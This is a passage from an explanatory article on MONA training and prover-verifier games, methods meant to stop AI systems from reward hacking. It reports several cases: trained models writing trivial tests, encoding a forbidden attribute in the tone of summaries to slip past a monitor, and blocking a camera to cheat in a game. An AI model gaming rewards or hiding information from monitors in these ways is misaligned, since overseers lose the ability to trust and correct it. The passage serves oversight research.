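| First step | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Total that ordinary training uses | Reward that MONA uses for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One easy test repeated | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the repeated test because using it makes the next step easier, but MONA gives the system no reason to prefer that test. If the overseer adds 0.05 of approval for covering more cases, the varied tests score 0.15 and the repeated test scores 0.1. In the second step, MONA rewards the system for passing whichever tests it has written.

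Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, so it may learn to mislead the overseer about a single step. For instance, MONA would not stop a chatbot from learning to flatter people if one flattering reply earned a high rating, or stop a system from writing a program that just stores the expected answers to its tests. Developers therefore need to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

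### What happened in the experiments

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming tasks like the sorting example. They told it to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating trivial tests, and its "sorting" program returned the list unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did much worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model improved throughout training. The researchers trained ten models with each method.

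A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

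The ordinarily trained model beat this limit by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants, whose nationality meant rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

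In a game on a 4-by-4 grid, an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera is meant to end the game after the first box, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data. The ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

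The MONA agent had an unusually good overseer, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added random errors to the approval, they had to train the agent to plan further ahead to get good results. Even with large errors, they could find a planning distance at which the agent did well without cheating. When an agent started out always cheating, training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

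Farquhar and colleagues also expected ordinary training to teach two agents bidding in auctions to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

The researchers designed these small tasks to contain a tempting cheat. The tasks provide good evidence that the method can remove the reward for a plan to cheat, but they don't show how useful the method would be for a system doing a real job.

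### The good plans it blocks

In a hypothetical game, the only reward comes at the end, and the true value of each opening move includes harm that the reward doesn't measure.

| Opening move | Reward it leads to | Overseer's forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brilliant but baffling | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Start of a harmful plan | 0.9 | 0.3 | −5 |

Ordinary training favours the harmful plan because it earns the most reward. The overseer forecasts 0.3 for both the harmful plan and the brilliant move, so MONA avoids both and favours the conventional move. If the reward measured everything that mattered, ordinary training would choose the brilliant move and MONA would only make the system worse.

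Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised people. In 2025 they advised against using the method on current systems, which they thought had limited potential for harm. The attack on Hugging Face has since given some reason to doubt that assumption. Farquhar and colleagues recommended studying MONA for much more capable systems whose bad plans people might not be able to detect or fix.

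They also argue that a MONA system can outperform its overseer. Suppose she can accurately estimate how well she would do after any action. A perfectly trained MONA system would then earn at least as much reward as she would, because at every step it would choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and her estimate. It might compare thousands of options and find one she would never have thought of. MONA therefore allows surprising choices whose value she can recognise when she sees them, and blocks those that still look bad to her.

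How many good surprises survive depends on what approval is based on. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, roughly from safest to riskiest:

1. whether the action would help the overseer finish the task herself
2. whether she expects it to help the AI finish
3. whether a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, expects it to help
4. what happens when she finishes the task in a realistic simulation or in reality
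5. what happens when the AI finishes it in a simulation
6. what happens when the AI finishes it in reality

The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the main experiments used the second option. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, fixed model, the system learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Showing overseers the results would help them appreciate a brilliant move, but it also brings back rewards for plans they don't understand.

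Amplified oversight could help people see why an unfamiliar step is good, making them less likely to reject it. The system could also explain each step before the overseer judges it, but this gives the system more opportunity to earn approval with a misleading explanation.

### Has anyone measured the loss?

Heath tested an imperfect overseer in the camera game, using a simple model trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

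Most of that gap may be unrelated to MONA. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original team used about a million, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that can barely do the task also has few chances to cheat. The result shows that replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one may be difficult, but it doesn't show how much performance a well-trained system would lose.

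Neither Heath nor the original team measured how many surprising but correct choices MONA blocks, and the camera game has no brilliant strategy for it to block. Go would be a better test, because researchers could train one program on wins and another on the approval of strong human players, then have them play each other. Winning is the only aim in Go, so if the second program were weaker, the method would have reduced its strength with no benefit to offset the loss.

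### Training a system to show its work

Another approach is to let a system find surprising answers but train it to present them in a form that a weaker judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. When they rewarded a model only for getting school mathematics problems right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

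The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so.

The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions what to look for in the next round. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people with little time got better at judging them. By the end, people could check these solutions about as well as they could check solutions from the original, less accurate model. Training against a small model also helped human judges, which is encouraging.

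The method worked with verifiers about a thousandth the size of the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of that size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. A judge may therefore need a minimum ability before this kind of training can help.

The checkable model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other. Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check.

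The translator must keep the solver's answer. In training, it earns more for a convincing solution when the solver is right and less when the solver is wrong. The results on a mathematics test were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of Kirchner's method | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the single model may have done so badly partly because it had no space to work out the answer before writing its proof.

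If this approach works more widely, it could preserve many correct surprises that MONA would block. The solver could find a strange answer in any way, as long as the translator could then produce a proof people can follow. As with any checked result, a clear proof would not show what the solver was aiming for. Both experiments also relied on problems with known answers, and few real decisions have known answers.

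### When is the price fair?

Suppose an overseer can choose between two systems. The first gets 80 of 100 tasks right, but she can't check its work. The second gets only 60 right, but she can check its work, and when she does, she accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The accuracies are Kirchner's, but the acceptance rates are invented. Accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses *L*. The last column shows what would happen if a translator made the first system's answers as easy to check as the second's.

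| Loss from a wrong answer (*L*) | Accept everything from the 80% system | Check the 60% system | Check the 80% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 46 | 68 |
| 5 | −20 | 34 | 62 |
| 10 | −120 | 14 | 52 |

Giving up 20 correct answers is worthwhile here once a mistake does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Above four times, the overseer does better to reject all the system's answers that she can't check than to accept them all. The last column is always best, so developers should look for ways to make surprising answers checkable before they settle for a less capable system.

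MONA is harder to justify when people can measure success accurately and failure does little harm. A Go program should be free to find strange moves, and a system that searches for mathematical proofs should be free to find strange ones if a computer can check them. MONA makes more sense for a system that runs a power grid or manages a company's money over many years, where a plan can score well while causing serious harm that nobody notices in time.

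In such cases, the plans that MONA blocks are also more likely to be bad than a random selection of surprising plans. Ordinary training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so if the reward measure has a flaw, training tends to produce plans that exploit it. But when MONA blocks a good plan, the system never learns to recommend it, so there is no record for an audit to find, as there would be if an overseer had wrongly overruled the recommendation.

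Developers could recover some of these plans by training an unrestricted system in an isolated simulation and studying what it finds. Once people understand why a strange plan works, they can approve its steps, and a MONA system can learn it. Go professionals now understand move 37, but developers first had to let AlphaGo find it, which was safe because the worst possible outcome was a lost game.
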